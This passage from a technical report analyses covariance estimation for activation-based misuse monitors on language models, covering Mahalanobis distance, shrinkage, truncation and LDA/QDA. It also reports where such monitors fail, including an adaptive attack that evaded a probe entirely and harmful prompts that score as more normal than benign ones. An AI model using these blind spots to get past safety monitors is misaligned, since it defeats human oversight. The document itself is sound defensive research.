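A company with a large service can easily collect 100,000 benign prompts, but an academic experiment with only a few thousand falls in the worst part of the table. Smaller text models need less data. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), the plain sample covariance became competitive with corrected versions at 1,500 examples in 768 dimensions, where γ is 0.51.

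Image researchers usually have far more examples per dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives a γ of about 0.01 for a network with 512 features like the one Kamoi and Kobayashi studied. Good results from such networks are therefore weak evidence of how the distance would perform on a language model with several thousand dimensions and a few thousand prompts.

### When vectors vary in length

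The formulas so far assume independent Gaussian examples. El Karoui shows that they are too optimistic if the examples vary in scale. Suppose each benign activation is μ + √τ g, the heavy-tailed model used earlier, with τ averaging 1. The inverse of the sample covariance is then too large by a factor k that solves

average over τ of 1/(1 + γτk) = 1 − γ.

If τ is always 1, the solution is k = 1/(1 − γ), as before. If τ varies, k is larger. Two datasets with the same true mean and covariance and the same number of examples can therefore give different errors.

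The effect is small unless the scale varies a great deal. With γ = 0.5, k is 2.01 instead of 2 if τ is 0.9 for half of the prompts and 1.1 for the other half, and 2.31 if the two values are 0.5 and 1.5. But if one prompt in ten has τ = 5.5 and the rest have 0.5, k is about 3.3, and the average D² of fresh prompts in 4,096 dimensions is about 13,700 instead of 8,192. When the scale varies moderately, its direct effect on D², described earlier, matters much more than its effect on the estimated covariance.

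El Karoui and Kösters explain the sensitivity geometrically. In high dimension, the standard random-matrix models imply that all examples have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. The predictions depend on this geometry, which they suggest checking with histograms of the lengths and of the inner products between pairs of examples. For language models, as noted earlier, varying lengths alone are weak evidence of heavy tails.

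### When tokens come from the same prompt

Using every token of each prompt provides more activations, but they are not independent, because tokens from one prompt share a topic, a language and a style. A thousand prompts of 500 tokens provide 500,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, γ would be 0.008 and there would be almost no inflation if those activations were independent.

El Karoui's equation also covers correlated examples if τ stands for the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between examples. Suppose half of the variance in every direction is shared by all tokens in a prompt and the other half is independent for each token. Then 499 of every 500 eigenvalues are 0.5 and the remaining one is 250.5. The equation gives k = 1.64, compared with 1.008 for independent tokens. Tokens from new prompts would have an average D² of about 6,700, and a chi-square threshold would flag practically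 all of them. Estimating the covariance from these 500,000 tokens inflates D² as much as estimating it from about 10,500 independent examples would.

The data contain many examples of how tokens differ within a prompt but only 1,000 examples of how prompts differ from each other. The differences between prompts cover at most 999 of the 4,096 directions. In the other 3,097, the sample covariance misses this variation, so its variance estimate is about half the true value.

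Using only the last token avoids this problem, but each prompt then provides just one example. Prompts from the same user or template can also be correlated, so a large traffic log may contain fewer independent examples than prompts.

The bootstrap is not a reliable way to measure the inflation. It draws n examples from the original n with replacement, refits the covariance and uses the change to estimate the original error. El Karoui proves that this generally gives the wrong answer in high dimension. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the refitted covariance is based on less data than the original. At γ = 0.5, the bootstrap estimate is that the inverse covariance is too large by a factor of 2.8, but the true factor is 2.

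The designer can measure the inflation factor directly by averaging D² over prompts held out of the fit and dividing by d. With 8,192 independent Gaussian examples in the fit, 100 held-out prompts would estimate the average D² of 8,192 with a standard error of about 26. If the monitor uses several tokens per prompt, the designer has to hold out whole prompts, because a held-out token from a prompt in the fit would look closer to the mean than a token from a new prompt.

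## How much of the estimation error does shrinkage repair?

Shrinkage makes the distance computable even with fewer examples than dimensions. In the most direct test on text, it recovered about two thirds of the AUROC lost to a poor covariance estimate. It works best when the true variances are similar in every direction. In language models, a few coordinates often vary far more than the rest, and the usual form of shrinkage can then either correct almost nothing or erase the evidence of misuse. Standardising the coordinates first prevents both failures when the excess variance lies in individual coordinates.

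### Adding a constant, or keeping only the variances

The simplest repair adds a small positive constant c to every diagonal entry of the sample covariance S, so that D² uses (S + cI)⁻¹. Each sample eigenvalue λ becomes λ + c, which is never zero, so the inverse always exists. The directions with the most underestimated variances lose the most influence. In the earlier case with two examples per dimension, adding 0.1 to the smallest sample variance, about 0.09, cuts its multiplier from 12 to 5.4. The right constant depends on the scale of the activations, since adding 0.1 barely changes a variance of 100 but makes a variance of 0.001 about 100 times larger.

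A designer can instead keep the diagonal of S and set every covariance to zero. This needs few examples, but the distance ignores correlations, and even small ones add up across many dimensions. Suppose activations are exactly Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. The diagonal-only D² still averages 4,096, but its standard deviation is 586, compared with 91 if the coordinates were uncorrelated. About 22% of benign prompts then exceed the chi-square threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate.

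Correlations between features can also account for most of a detector's gain over Euclidean distance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) used 272 features from an image network to look for defects in product photographs. A full covariance, stabilised by shrinkage, gave an AUROC of 96.7%. Using only the variances gave 85.1%, little better than the 82.9% from Euclidean distance.

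### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

The most widely used method takes a weighted average of S and a much simpler matrix. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, use

Ŝ = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI,

where m is the average sample variance, tr(S)/d, and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The target mI has the same variance in every direction and no covariances. Each sample eigenvalue moves a fraction ρ of the way toward m, which counteracts the excessive spread that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. The eigenvectors stay the same.

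The best weight depends on how inaccurate S is. Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, divided by d. The expected value of ‖Ŝ − Σ‖² is lowest when

ρ = (expected ‖S − Σ‖²) / (expected ‖S − mI‖²).

The numerator is the error of S, and the denominator measures how far S is from the target. The designer does not know Σ but can estimate both quantities from the data:

1. Compute S, m and T = ‖S − mI‖².
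2. For each example, form the matrix (xₖ − x̄)(xₖ − x̄)ᵀ and measure its squared distance from S.
3. Add up these squared distances and divide by n² to get B, an estimate of the error of S.
4. Set ρ = B/T, or 1 if B is larger than T.

S is the average of the matrices in step 2, so the variation among them indicates how accurate S is. The method does not assume Gaussian data. The weight equals the share of the expected squared error that shrinkage removes, so with a weight of 0.3, shrinkage removes 30% of that error.

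The table shows how shrinkage improves detection when the target is exactly right. The true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions, the designer has 8,192 Gaussian examples, and misuse adds 300 to the true D².

| Weight on the target | Average D² of fresh benign prompts | Misuse caught at a true 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,192 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 6,582 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4,600 | 92% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 94% |

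Ledoit and Wolf's formula would give a weight close to 1 here and recover nearly all the lost detection. Real activations do not have equal variances, so the weight has to balance noise in the sample covariance S against error in the target.

The formula chooses the shrinkage weight that minimises squared error in the covariance matrix, but a monitor uses the inverse of that matrix. Suppose the true variances in two directions are 1,000 and 0.1. Estimating the first as 990 adds 100 to the squared error but changes that direction's contribution to D² by only 1%. Estimating the second as 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but doubles its contribution. The weight therefore mostly reflects the high-variance directions, while D² is most sensitive to errors in the low-variance ones. The formula also doesn't account for the direction in which misuse shifts activations.

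Shrinkage also doesn't make a chi-square threshold valid. Rippel and colleagues used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage with a threshold meant to flag 0.3% of normal images, but with one small network it flagged 99.8% of them. Adding altered copies of the training images to the fit reduced this to 13.5%.

### A test with five examples per class

The clearest evidence on text comes from *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, Amazon, copyright 2023). The researchers studied virtual assistants, which have to recognise requests that match none of the intents (kinds of request) they support. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five labelled requests per intent. They then scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent's mean, using one covariance for all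 intents, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new training examples.

One experiment isolated the effect of covariance error by keeping the five-example training and changing only the data used to estimate the covariance. On the ROSTD dataset, estimating it from the 60 training requests gave an AUROC of about 85%. Estimating it from about 30,000 requests, which a designer in this position would not have, raised the AUROC to 98.9%. The model's activations therefore already separated supported from unsupported requests, but the poor covariance estimate hid most of the difference.

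With the original 60 requests and a fixed shrinkage weight of 0.1, AUROC was 94.4%, which closed about two thirds of the gap. At the threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests, the monitor wrongly flagged 36% of supported ones with the plain covariance, 19% with shrinkage and 4% with the 30,000-request covariance. Shrinkage removed just over half of the excess false alarms, a smaller improvement than in AUROC.

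The next table gives AUROC in percent for four ways of estimating the covariance. When S has no inverse, the plain method uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions the examples do not cover.

| Dataset and number of examples | Plain | Variances only | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad intents, 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS, 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
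| ROSTD, 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| CLINC150, 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150, 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

Keeping only the variances did almost as well as shrinkage, and slightly better on SNIPS. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeats, which had a standard deviation of about three points on ROSTD and SNIPS. With so few examples, most of the benefit apparently came from discarding unreliable covariances, however this was done. By 1,500 examples, shrinkage no longer helped (96.05% compared with 96.07% for the plain covariance), and ignoring correlations had started to make results slightly worse.

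One result does not fit the Gaussian theory. On ROSTD, AUROC rose steeply as the number of requests used to estimate the covariance grew to about 400, and only modestly after that, although 400 examples cannot span 768 dimensions. Training the model further on the task may have concentrated the useful differences in a few directions. If so, a chat model that has not been trained to sort requests may need more data.

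The repaired distance was also only about as good as scores that need no covariance. The energy score, which is based on the classifier's outputs, reached 93.9% on ROSTD and slightly outperformed shrinkage on CLINC150 with 750 examples. A one-class misuse monitor cannot use the energy score because it has no classifier trained to distinguish kinds of request.

### How an outlier dimension swamps the signal

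None of these tests shows what happens when one coordinate has far more variance than the others. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 40,960 and the rest have a variance of 1. The average variance is then about 11, almost all of it from the outlier. With a weight of 0.1, an ordinary coordinate's variance becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0,

so it loses half its influence on D². If a further direction has a variance of 0.01, shrinkage changes it to about 1.11 and the direction loses 99% of its influence. An offset of 0.5 there is five standard deviations and should add 25 to D², but after shrinkage it adds about 0.2.

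Shrinkage that halves the influence of every ordinary coordinate hardly affects the ranking of prompts. The damage comes from reducing the influence of some coordinates more than others. Suppose half of the ordinary coordinates have a variance of 1 and half have 0.01, and misuse adds 300 to D² through the low-variance half. With the true covariance, the monitor catches 94% of misuse at a 5% false alarm rate. If the designer shrinks this matrix with a weight of 0.1 and resets the threshold to keep the same false alarm rate, the monitor catches 6%, barely more than chance. But if misuse shifts the coordinates with variance 1 instead, shrinkage raises detection above 99%, because it suppresses noise from the low-variance half.

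Shrinkage toward equal variances moves D² closer to Euclidean distance, which gives the most weight to high-variance directions. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) found in *SSD* that the highest-variance directions in an image network dominated Euclidean distance but were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones. Heavy shrinkage would hurt detection in such a network.

Ledoit and Wolf's formula gives a weight of 0.1 here only when there are about 20 examples. The outlier puts S extremely far from the target, which makes the denominator of ρ very large. With 8,192 Gaussian examples, the weight is about 0.0003. This adds only 0.003 to the ordinary variances and lowers the average D² of fresh benign prompts from 8,192 to about 8,100, when the correct value is 4,096. The formula avoids most of the swamping but leaves nearly all of the original error. Ledoit and Wolf (2012)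 acknowledge in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that their earlier method hardly improves on S when the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed.

Both problems disappear if the designer first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The outlier's variance becomes 1, like the others, so the target is right. The formula then gives a weight near 1, and the average D² falls to about 4,096. In the original units, this is equivalent to shrinking S toward its own diagonal instead of mI. JuliaHub's *Linear shrinkage estimators*, the documentation for a statistics package, describes this target as very common.

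Some recent studies of language models standardise before shrinking, though on small sets of derived measurements. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to six standardised features measured in 150 cases. If the shrinkage weight reaches 1, Mahalanobis distance becomes identical to Euclidean distance. In the four main comparisons, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance changed the score by at most 0.09.

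Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, standardised 77 measurements of how a fine-tuned transformer responds when some of its attention heads are switched off. A one-class detector with shrinkage recognised a kind of document left out of training as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.911. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.985 on the same measurements. Balachandran argues that shrinkage can only partly repair the distance when the signal lies in high-variance directions, because dividing by the variance suppresses it.

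Standardising does not help if the excess variance is spread over many coordinates. If the high-variance direction in the example pointed equally along all 4,096 coordinates, each would have a variance of about 11, and standardising would divide them all by the same number. That direction would still dominate, and a shrinkage weight of 0.1 would still cause swamping.

In that case the designer can treat the dominant direction separately. Ledoit and Wolf did something similar for share prices, which tend to rise and fall together. Their target assumes that each share moves with a common market index, plus its own independent noise. For activations, the dominant direction would replace the index, so its variance would not inflate the target for the other directions.

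Rare massive activations also interfere with standardising. In the earlier example, one coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of each prompt. Dividing by its overall standard deviation of about 45 reduces its variance at ordinary tokens from 1 to about 0.0005. Even mild shrinkage then hides anything unusual in that coordinate. Fitting only to activations from the token position that the monitor reads can avoid the problem.

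### Correcting each eigenvalue separately

Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the eigenvectors of S but corrects each eigenvalue separately. The ideal replacement is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance along the i-th sample eigenvector uᵢ. Computing this variance exactly requires knowing Σ, but in high dimension the variance can be approximated from the distribution of the sample eigenvalues.

Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical nonlinear shrinkage of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, give a direct formula for the case with more examples than dimensions. The designer computes the eigenvalues of S, smooths them into a density f, and computes the Hilbert transform H of that density. H is positive at λ if many eigenvalues lie just above it and negative if many lie just below. Each eigenvalue then becomes

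λ / ([πγλf(λ)]² + [1 − γ − πγλH(λ)]²),

where γ is again d/n. The designer recombines the new eigenvalues with the old eigenvectors.

The formula moves each eigenvalue toward its closest and most numerous neighbours, whereas the 2004 method, linear shrinkage, moves them all toward one average. Ledoit and Wolf give an example with 2,500 true eigenvalues of 0.8 and 1,500 of 2, whose average is 1.25. A sample eigenvalue of 1.1 probably belongs to the lower group and should go down, but linear shrinkage moves it up toward 1.25. In the outlier example, an eigenvalue near 40,960 has almost no influence on how the formula adjusts the thousands of eigenvalues near 1.

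In simulations with 200 dimensions and 600 examples, linear shrinkage achieved 50% of the best possible improvement over S, and the new formula achieved 97%. With 10,000 dimensions and 30,000 examples, the figures were 49.7% and 99.9%, and the computation took under two minutes on a desktop computer. The method is therefore fast enough for any common activation size.

Improvement here refers to a problem from finance, finding the combination of variables with the lowest true variance under a constraint. Fitting a two-class monitor is the same problem if the designer knows the difference δ between the class means, because the best linear score is the combination with the lowest variance among those that separate the means by a fixed amount. Ledoit and Wolf minimise a loss that corresponds to a δ pointing in a random direction, so nonlinear shrinkage is close to optimal for LDA in that case.

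In practice, the designer has to estimate δ, which changes the best correction. Lolas derived the classification error of LDA for any way of shrinking the eigenvalues and showed that the rule that minimises it differs from the one that minimises the covariance error. Combining nonlinear shrinkage with a constant added to the diagonal comes close to the optimum. The designer has to tune only the constant, so this takes no more tuning than the simplest repair.

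There is no equivalent result for a one-class detector, because its error depends on unknown misuse. But the designer can at least estimate the inverse covariance directly. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) describe estimating the covariance and then inverting it as ad hoc, and report markedly better results from shrinking the inverse eigenvalues instead. Their 2022 paper, *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices*, develops a simpler formula that also works on the inverse eigenvalues.

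The theory behind these formulas assumes that examples are independent, which is false when many tokens come from one prompt. It also assumes that each example is a linear mixture of independent variables, which is false when all coordinates of a prompt share a scale.

### Keeping only the leading directions

Truncation drops the directions with the least sample variance and computes D² from the rest. With 8,192 examples, keeping 400 of 4,096 directions lowers the dimension ratio from 0.5 to about 0.05. *TrajGuard* combines truncation with shrinkage of each class's covariance.

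The designer has to decide how many directions to keep. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) proposes a rule that needs no examples of what the detector should catch. It sorts the directions from largest to smallest variance and finds the point where the running total reaches 95% of the variance. If the direction at that point has less than 1% of the largest direction's variance, the rule keeps enough directions to reach 99%. Otherwise it stops at 95%, on the reasoning that a slowly falling tail contains many noisy directions.

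The truncated distance outperformed both Euclidean and full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons across three image models of the CLIP family, but the size of the gain varied. For MetaCLIP2, a model trained on image captions, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.906 on images very different from ImageNet, but only from 0.739 to 0.759 on similar ones.

An outlier dimension can make this rule fail too. In the example with one variance of 40,960 and 4,095 variances of 1, the rule keeps the outlier and 3,645 ordinary directions. Sampling noise alone determines which 450 it drops, because the ordinary directions all have the same true variance. If the outlier's variance were 80,000, it would account for just over 95% of the total, and the rule would keep only that direction. Standardising first would again prevent this if the outlier is a single coordinate.

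Rippel and colleagues found that truncation can also remove the signal. In their product photographs, dropping the lowest-variance directions, which together held 1% of the variance, lowered AUROC from 96.7% to 93.4%. Dropping those that held the last 5% lowered it to 87.1%. Using only the directions with the last 1% gave 96.1%, almost as high as using all of them. This result and the gains from ReMaD are both for images, so they don't establish whether truncation would help a language model monitor.

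### Robust estimators for heavy tails

Shrinkage does not address the influence of extreme examples. In the heavy-tailed model used earlier, a prompt's deviation from the mean is √τ g, so its contribution to S is proportional to τ and a few prompts can dominate the estimate. Tyler's estimator removes this effect by weighting each example by the inverse of its own squared distance. It is the matrix Σ̂ that satisfies

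Σ̂ = (d/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ / [(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (xᵢ − μ)].

The designer starts with the identity matrix, then repeatedly computes every example's D², reweights the examples, and recomputes the matrix until it stops changing. Scaling an example's deviation leaves its term unchanged, because the scale factor appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator. So if the mean is known, τ has no effect on the estimate.

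The estimator determines only the relative sizes of the variances and covariances, so the designer has to set the overall scale separately. It also needs more examples than dimensions. With two examples per dimension, the inverse of its estimate is too large by a factor of about two, as for ordinary Gaussian data. Mixing in some of the identity matrix at each step helps, but the designer must then again choose a target and a weight.

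Even a perfect robust estimate would not remove τ from a new prompt's D², which is usually the larger problem.

### Harm directions in language models

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) provides the most relevant test on a current kind of language model, using a two-class monitor. Mohammad and Bayazıt computed a "harm direction" at every layer using LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. They projected the hidden state at the last prompt token onto each layer's direction and trained a small network to classify prompts from the sequence of projections.

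They also tried other ways of computing the direction. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the harmful and benign classes. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

| Method for the harm direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | – |
| Difference between class means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | – |
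| LDA, plain inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, constant of 0.01 on the diagonal | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

LDA without shrinkage did much worse than a random direction. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised F1 by about 25 points, but most of that gain does not require estimating a covariance. The difference between the class means, which LDA reduces to when the shrinkage weight is 1, came within 0.5 to 0.8 points of the best result. Correcting for variances alone did slightly worse than using the difference between the means uncorrected.

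With 100 examples, the fixed constant scored 2.1 points higher than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in Mohammad and Bayazıt's results, although they write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce. With the full training data, Ledoit–Wolf was ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 they treat as statistically significant. A designer with labelled harmful prompts can instead try several shrinkage weights and keep the one that detects the most misuse on held-out prompts, which is not possible with a one-class detector.

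## Do harmful and benign prompts share one covariance?

Harmful and benign prompts probably don't share one covariance, but the size of the difference is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two covariance matrices on the activations that misuse monitors read. The difference matters much less for a linear rule, such as the harm directions that Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted, than for a one-class distance such as D². If harmful activations vary 5% less than benign ones in each of 4,096 directions, and the means are equal, harmful prompts will usually have a lower D² than benign ones and so look more normal.

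### Why equality is doubtful

A covariance matrix describes a particular collection of prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt point out that prompts with the same label differ in length, wording and rhetorical style. There is no reason for these differences to be equally large among harmful and benign prompts, especially when researchers collect the two sets in different ways.

Harmful test sets often come from a few templates. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests its monitor on 1,050 harmful requests, applying each of ten jailbreak methods to 105 of them. Some of these methods wrap every request in the same text, so the prompts each one produces share most of their words. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) describes one of its attack sets as simplistic and repetitive because of how it was made. The paper's classifier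 easily recognised the kinds of attack in its training data but failed on a kind the training data lacked.

Benign prompts also come from different distributions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes on hidden states and found that their scores separated two harmless collections of text with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.87. The second probe was worse at separating harmful prompts from benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. At a threshold meant to block 1% of a general instruction collection, the first probe blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a misuse benchmark.

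The choice of benign prompts also affects how easily harmful ones can be distinguished from them. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a jailbreak detector separated the two classes less well when routine chat requests were replaced with harmless prompts on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story. A covariance fitted to the routine requests would describe the sensitive ones poorly.

Attackers can also change the harmful distribution on purpose. The first probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of the 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten. A covariance fitted to past attacks may therefore be wrong for new ones.

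### The nearest measurement

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It reduces sentence representations to 50 dimensions, estimates a covariance for each class from 100 sentences, and measures how much the two matrices differ. It then shuffles the class labels 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. For hate speech, the difference was a third as large as for pairs of academic classes, and it was not consistent across models. The paper concludes that neither the location nor the shape of the distributions carries a reliable signal of hate speech.

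This is weak evidence that the covariances are equal, because 100 sentences are too few to reveal a small difference. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 50 dimensions for both classes. Sampling error alone would make the difference between the two estimated matrices about as large as the covariance matrix itself, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. A true difference of 5% in every variance would be about a twentieth of that size, so the shuffling test would almost certainly miss it. The researchers also placed the same instruction before every sentence, which they say pulls the representations together. Hate speech also differs from requests for help with an attack.

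According to the class-variance scores discussed earlier, image classes can differ a lot in covariance. Those classes are types of objects, so the result may not apply to harmful and benign requests.

A monitor designer could measure the most important part of the difference with few harmful examples. The designer fits Σ_B to benign prompts, then computes the average of

(x − μ_H)ᵀ Σ_B⁻¹ (x − μ_H)

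over held-out harmful prompts, and divides it by the corresponding average for held-out benign prompts around their own mean. A ratio of 0.95 would mean that harmful activations vary 5% less overall, in units of the benign variance. Estimation error in Σ_B inflates both averages by the same factor, so it cancels. For Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, 100 harmful prompts give this ratio with a standard error of about 0.2%. If the scale of the activations varies by 10% between prompts, the standard error is about 1%, still small enough to detect a 5% difference.

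### The linear rule in one dimension

A linear rule's error rates depend on the class covariances only through the variance of its score within each class. In the earlier example, benign scores are centred at 0, harmful scores are centred at 4, and the threshold is at the midpoint, 2. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, both error rates are 2.3%.

If the harmful standard deviation is 2 instead, the false alarm rate stays at 2.3% because the benign scores haven't changed. But the threshold is now only one harmful standard deviation below the harmful mean, so the monitor misses 16% of misuse. A designer who assumed equal variances and pooled two equal-sized classes would estimate a shared variance of 2.5 and expect both error rates to be about 10%. The designer would see fewer false alarms than expected but might not notice the extra misses, since nobody reports them.

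The QDA rule for these two distributions flags scores above 1.66 and also below −4.33, where the wider harmful distribution is again more probable. It misses 12% of misuse but flags 4.9% of benign prompts. If the designer moves the threshold to bring false alarms back to 2.3%, the QDA rule misses 16%, the same as the linear rule. The extra misses therefore come from the greater overlap between the classes, and modelling the variances correctly does not remove them.

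Benign prompts may well vary more than harmful ones. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while harmful scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If both are Gaussian, a threshold at the midpoint between the means misses 2.3% of misuse but flags 16% of benign prompts. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts false alarms to 2.3%, but the monitor then misses half of the misuse.

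Small differences in covariance make the linear rule only slightly worse. If the variance is 5% higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones, the share of missed misuse rises from 2.3% to 2.5%.

### The one-class distance in 4,096 dimensions

D² adds up the variance in every direction, so small differences accumulate. Let δ be the difference between the harmful and benign means. The average D² of harmful prompts, measured from the benign mean with the benign covariance, is

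tr(Σ_B⁻¹Σ_H) + δᵀΣ_B⁻¹δ.

The first term is the total variance of harmful prompts, measured relative to the benign covariance. When the two covariances are equal, it equals d, the average D² of benign prompts. The second term comes from the shift in the mean. On average, harmful prompts look less anomalous than benign ones whenever the two terms sum to less than d.

The table assumes that both classes are Gaussian with d = 4,096 and that the designer knows the benign mean and covariance exactly. Its last two rows add the mean shift from earlier examples, which contributes 300 to D².

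| Harmful variance in every direction | Added by the mean shift | Average D² of harmful prompts | AUROC | Misuse caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 0 | 4,301 | 0.94 | 72% |
| Equal | 0 | 4,096 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5% lower | 0 | 3,891 | 0.05 | 0.003% |
| Equal | 300 | 4,396 | 0.99 | 94% |
| 5% lower | 300 | 4,191 | 0.77 | 28% |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that the classes are almost completely separated, but in the wrong order, with harmful prompts at smaller distances than benign ones. A monitor that flagged unusually small distances would detect this misuse very well. But the designer of a one-class monitor has no harmful examples, so they cannot know whether misuse will produce small or large distances. Flagging both extremes, at thresholds that each flag 2.5% of benign prompts, would catch 64% of misuse when the harmful variance is 5% lower than the benign variance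 and 60% when it is 5% higher.

The linear rule is useless in the first three rows because δ is zero, which makes its weight vector Σ⁻¹δ zero too. In those rows, all the information about the class is in the covariance.

A narrow set of harmful prompts can still produce large distances. If a template always gives the same activation, its variance is zero and D² comes entirely from the mean shift. Such prompts look unusual only if the shift adds more than 4,096. Jailbreak templates written in strange language could easily exceed that amount, while plainly worded requests that are similar to one another could fall below it.

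The results of Min and colleagues fit this pattern. Their one-class detector often missed plainly worded harmful requests, but a supervised detector that used the same hidden states and had been trained on labelled jailbreaks reached AUROCs of 0.986 to 0.999 on them. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to detect these requests, even though the requests did not reliably have larger distances. The experiment does not show whether the harmful activations had a smaller variance or only a modest shift in the mean.

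Heavy tails weaken the effect whether the harmful variance is higher or lower than the benign variance. If the shared scale of the activations varies by 10% between prompts, as in the heavy-tailed model used earlier, a 5% higher harmful variance gives an AUROC of 0.63 instead of 0.94, and a 5% lower one gives 0.36 instead of 0.05.

### What separate covariances cost

QDA fits a covariance to each class, so it can use a difference in either direction. With the true covariances, it would reach an AUROC of about 0.94 or 0.95 in the two examples with no mean shift and a 5% difference in variance. But in 4,096 dimensions, it has to estimate about 8.4 million covariance entries per class (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). LDA pools both classes to estimate one covariance matrix, and its final rule has only 4,096 weights and a constant.

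Suppose the designer has 9,000 benign and 9,000 harmful examples, the means are equal, and the harmful variance is 5% higher in every direction. QDA without shrinkage has an AUROC of only about 0.52, while a one-class distance fitted to the benign examples reaches about 0.88. QDA does worse because it subtracts one estimated distance from another, which cancels most of the variation they share, including the overall size of the deviation, the only signal in this example. The estimation errors in the two covariance matrices are independent, so they do not cancel.

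The result changes if the covariances differ strongly in a few directions. Suppose harmful activations have twice the benign variance in 64 directions and the same variance in the other 4,032. QDA with the true covariances has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the one-class distance. Estimating both full matrices from 9,000 examples per class reduces QDA's AUROC to about 0.58. If the designer could identify the 64 directions and fit QDA only in those, the AUROC would return to about 0.99.

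In *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues (2017) derived general conditions for LDA and QDA with a stabilised inverse covariance, similar to adding a constant to the diagonal. They assumed two Gaussian classes with different means and covariances, and let the dimension and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio.

In their analysis, LDA does better than chance if the distance between the class means stays constant as the dimension grows. LDA does not use the difference between the covariances, but if the largest difference in variance along any direction shrinks toward zero, its error approaches what it would be with equal covariances.

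QDA needs a much larger difference between the means. The squared distance between them must grow in proportion to √d to affect the result, because otherwise the errors in the two estimated covariances outweigh it. QDA can also separate the classes by their covariances if these differ clearly in about √d directions. For d = 4,096, √d is 64, but the theory gives rates of growth rather than exact cut-offs.

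Elkhalil and colleagues recommend LDA if the Frobenius norm of Σ_B − Σ_H, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, stays bounded as the dimension grows. If the distance between the means is bounded too, QDA's total error tends to 50%, the rate for guessing. In the example with a benign variance of 1 and a harmful variance of 1.05 in all 4,096 directions, the norm is 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, which is small by this standard and consistent with the AUROC of 0.52. In the example with 64 doubled variances, the norm is 8, and QDA works if the designer can avoid estimating the other directions.

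Unequal class sizes can also bias QDA. Elkhalil and colleagues show that if the gap between the two sample sizes keeps growing with the dimension, QDA eventually assigns every input to the same class. With 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples from the same distribution in 4,096 dimensions, plain QDA's log likelihood ratio averages about 570 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of about 115, so the monitor would flag practically every prompt. This happens because the benign covariance is estimated from less data, which inflates distances from the benign class more than distances from the harmful class. Setting the threshold from held-out benign prompts removes this constant offset but not the noise in the ranking.

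The theory assumes that no direction has an extremely large variance, so a designer would have to deal with outlier dimensions before relying on it. It also assumes Gaussian classes, though Elkhalil and colleagues report that its predictions were accurate on images of handwritten digits.

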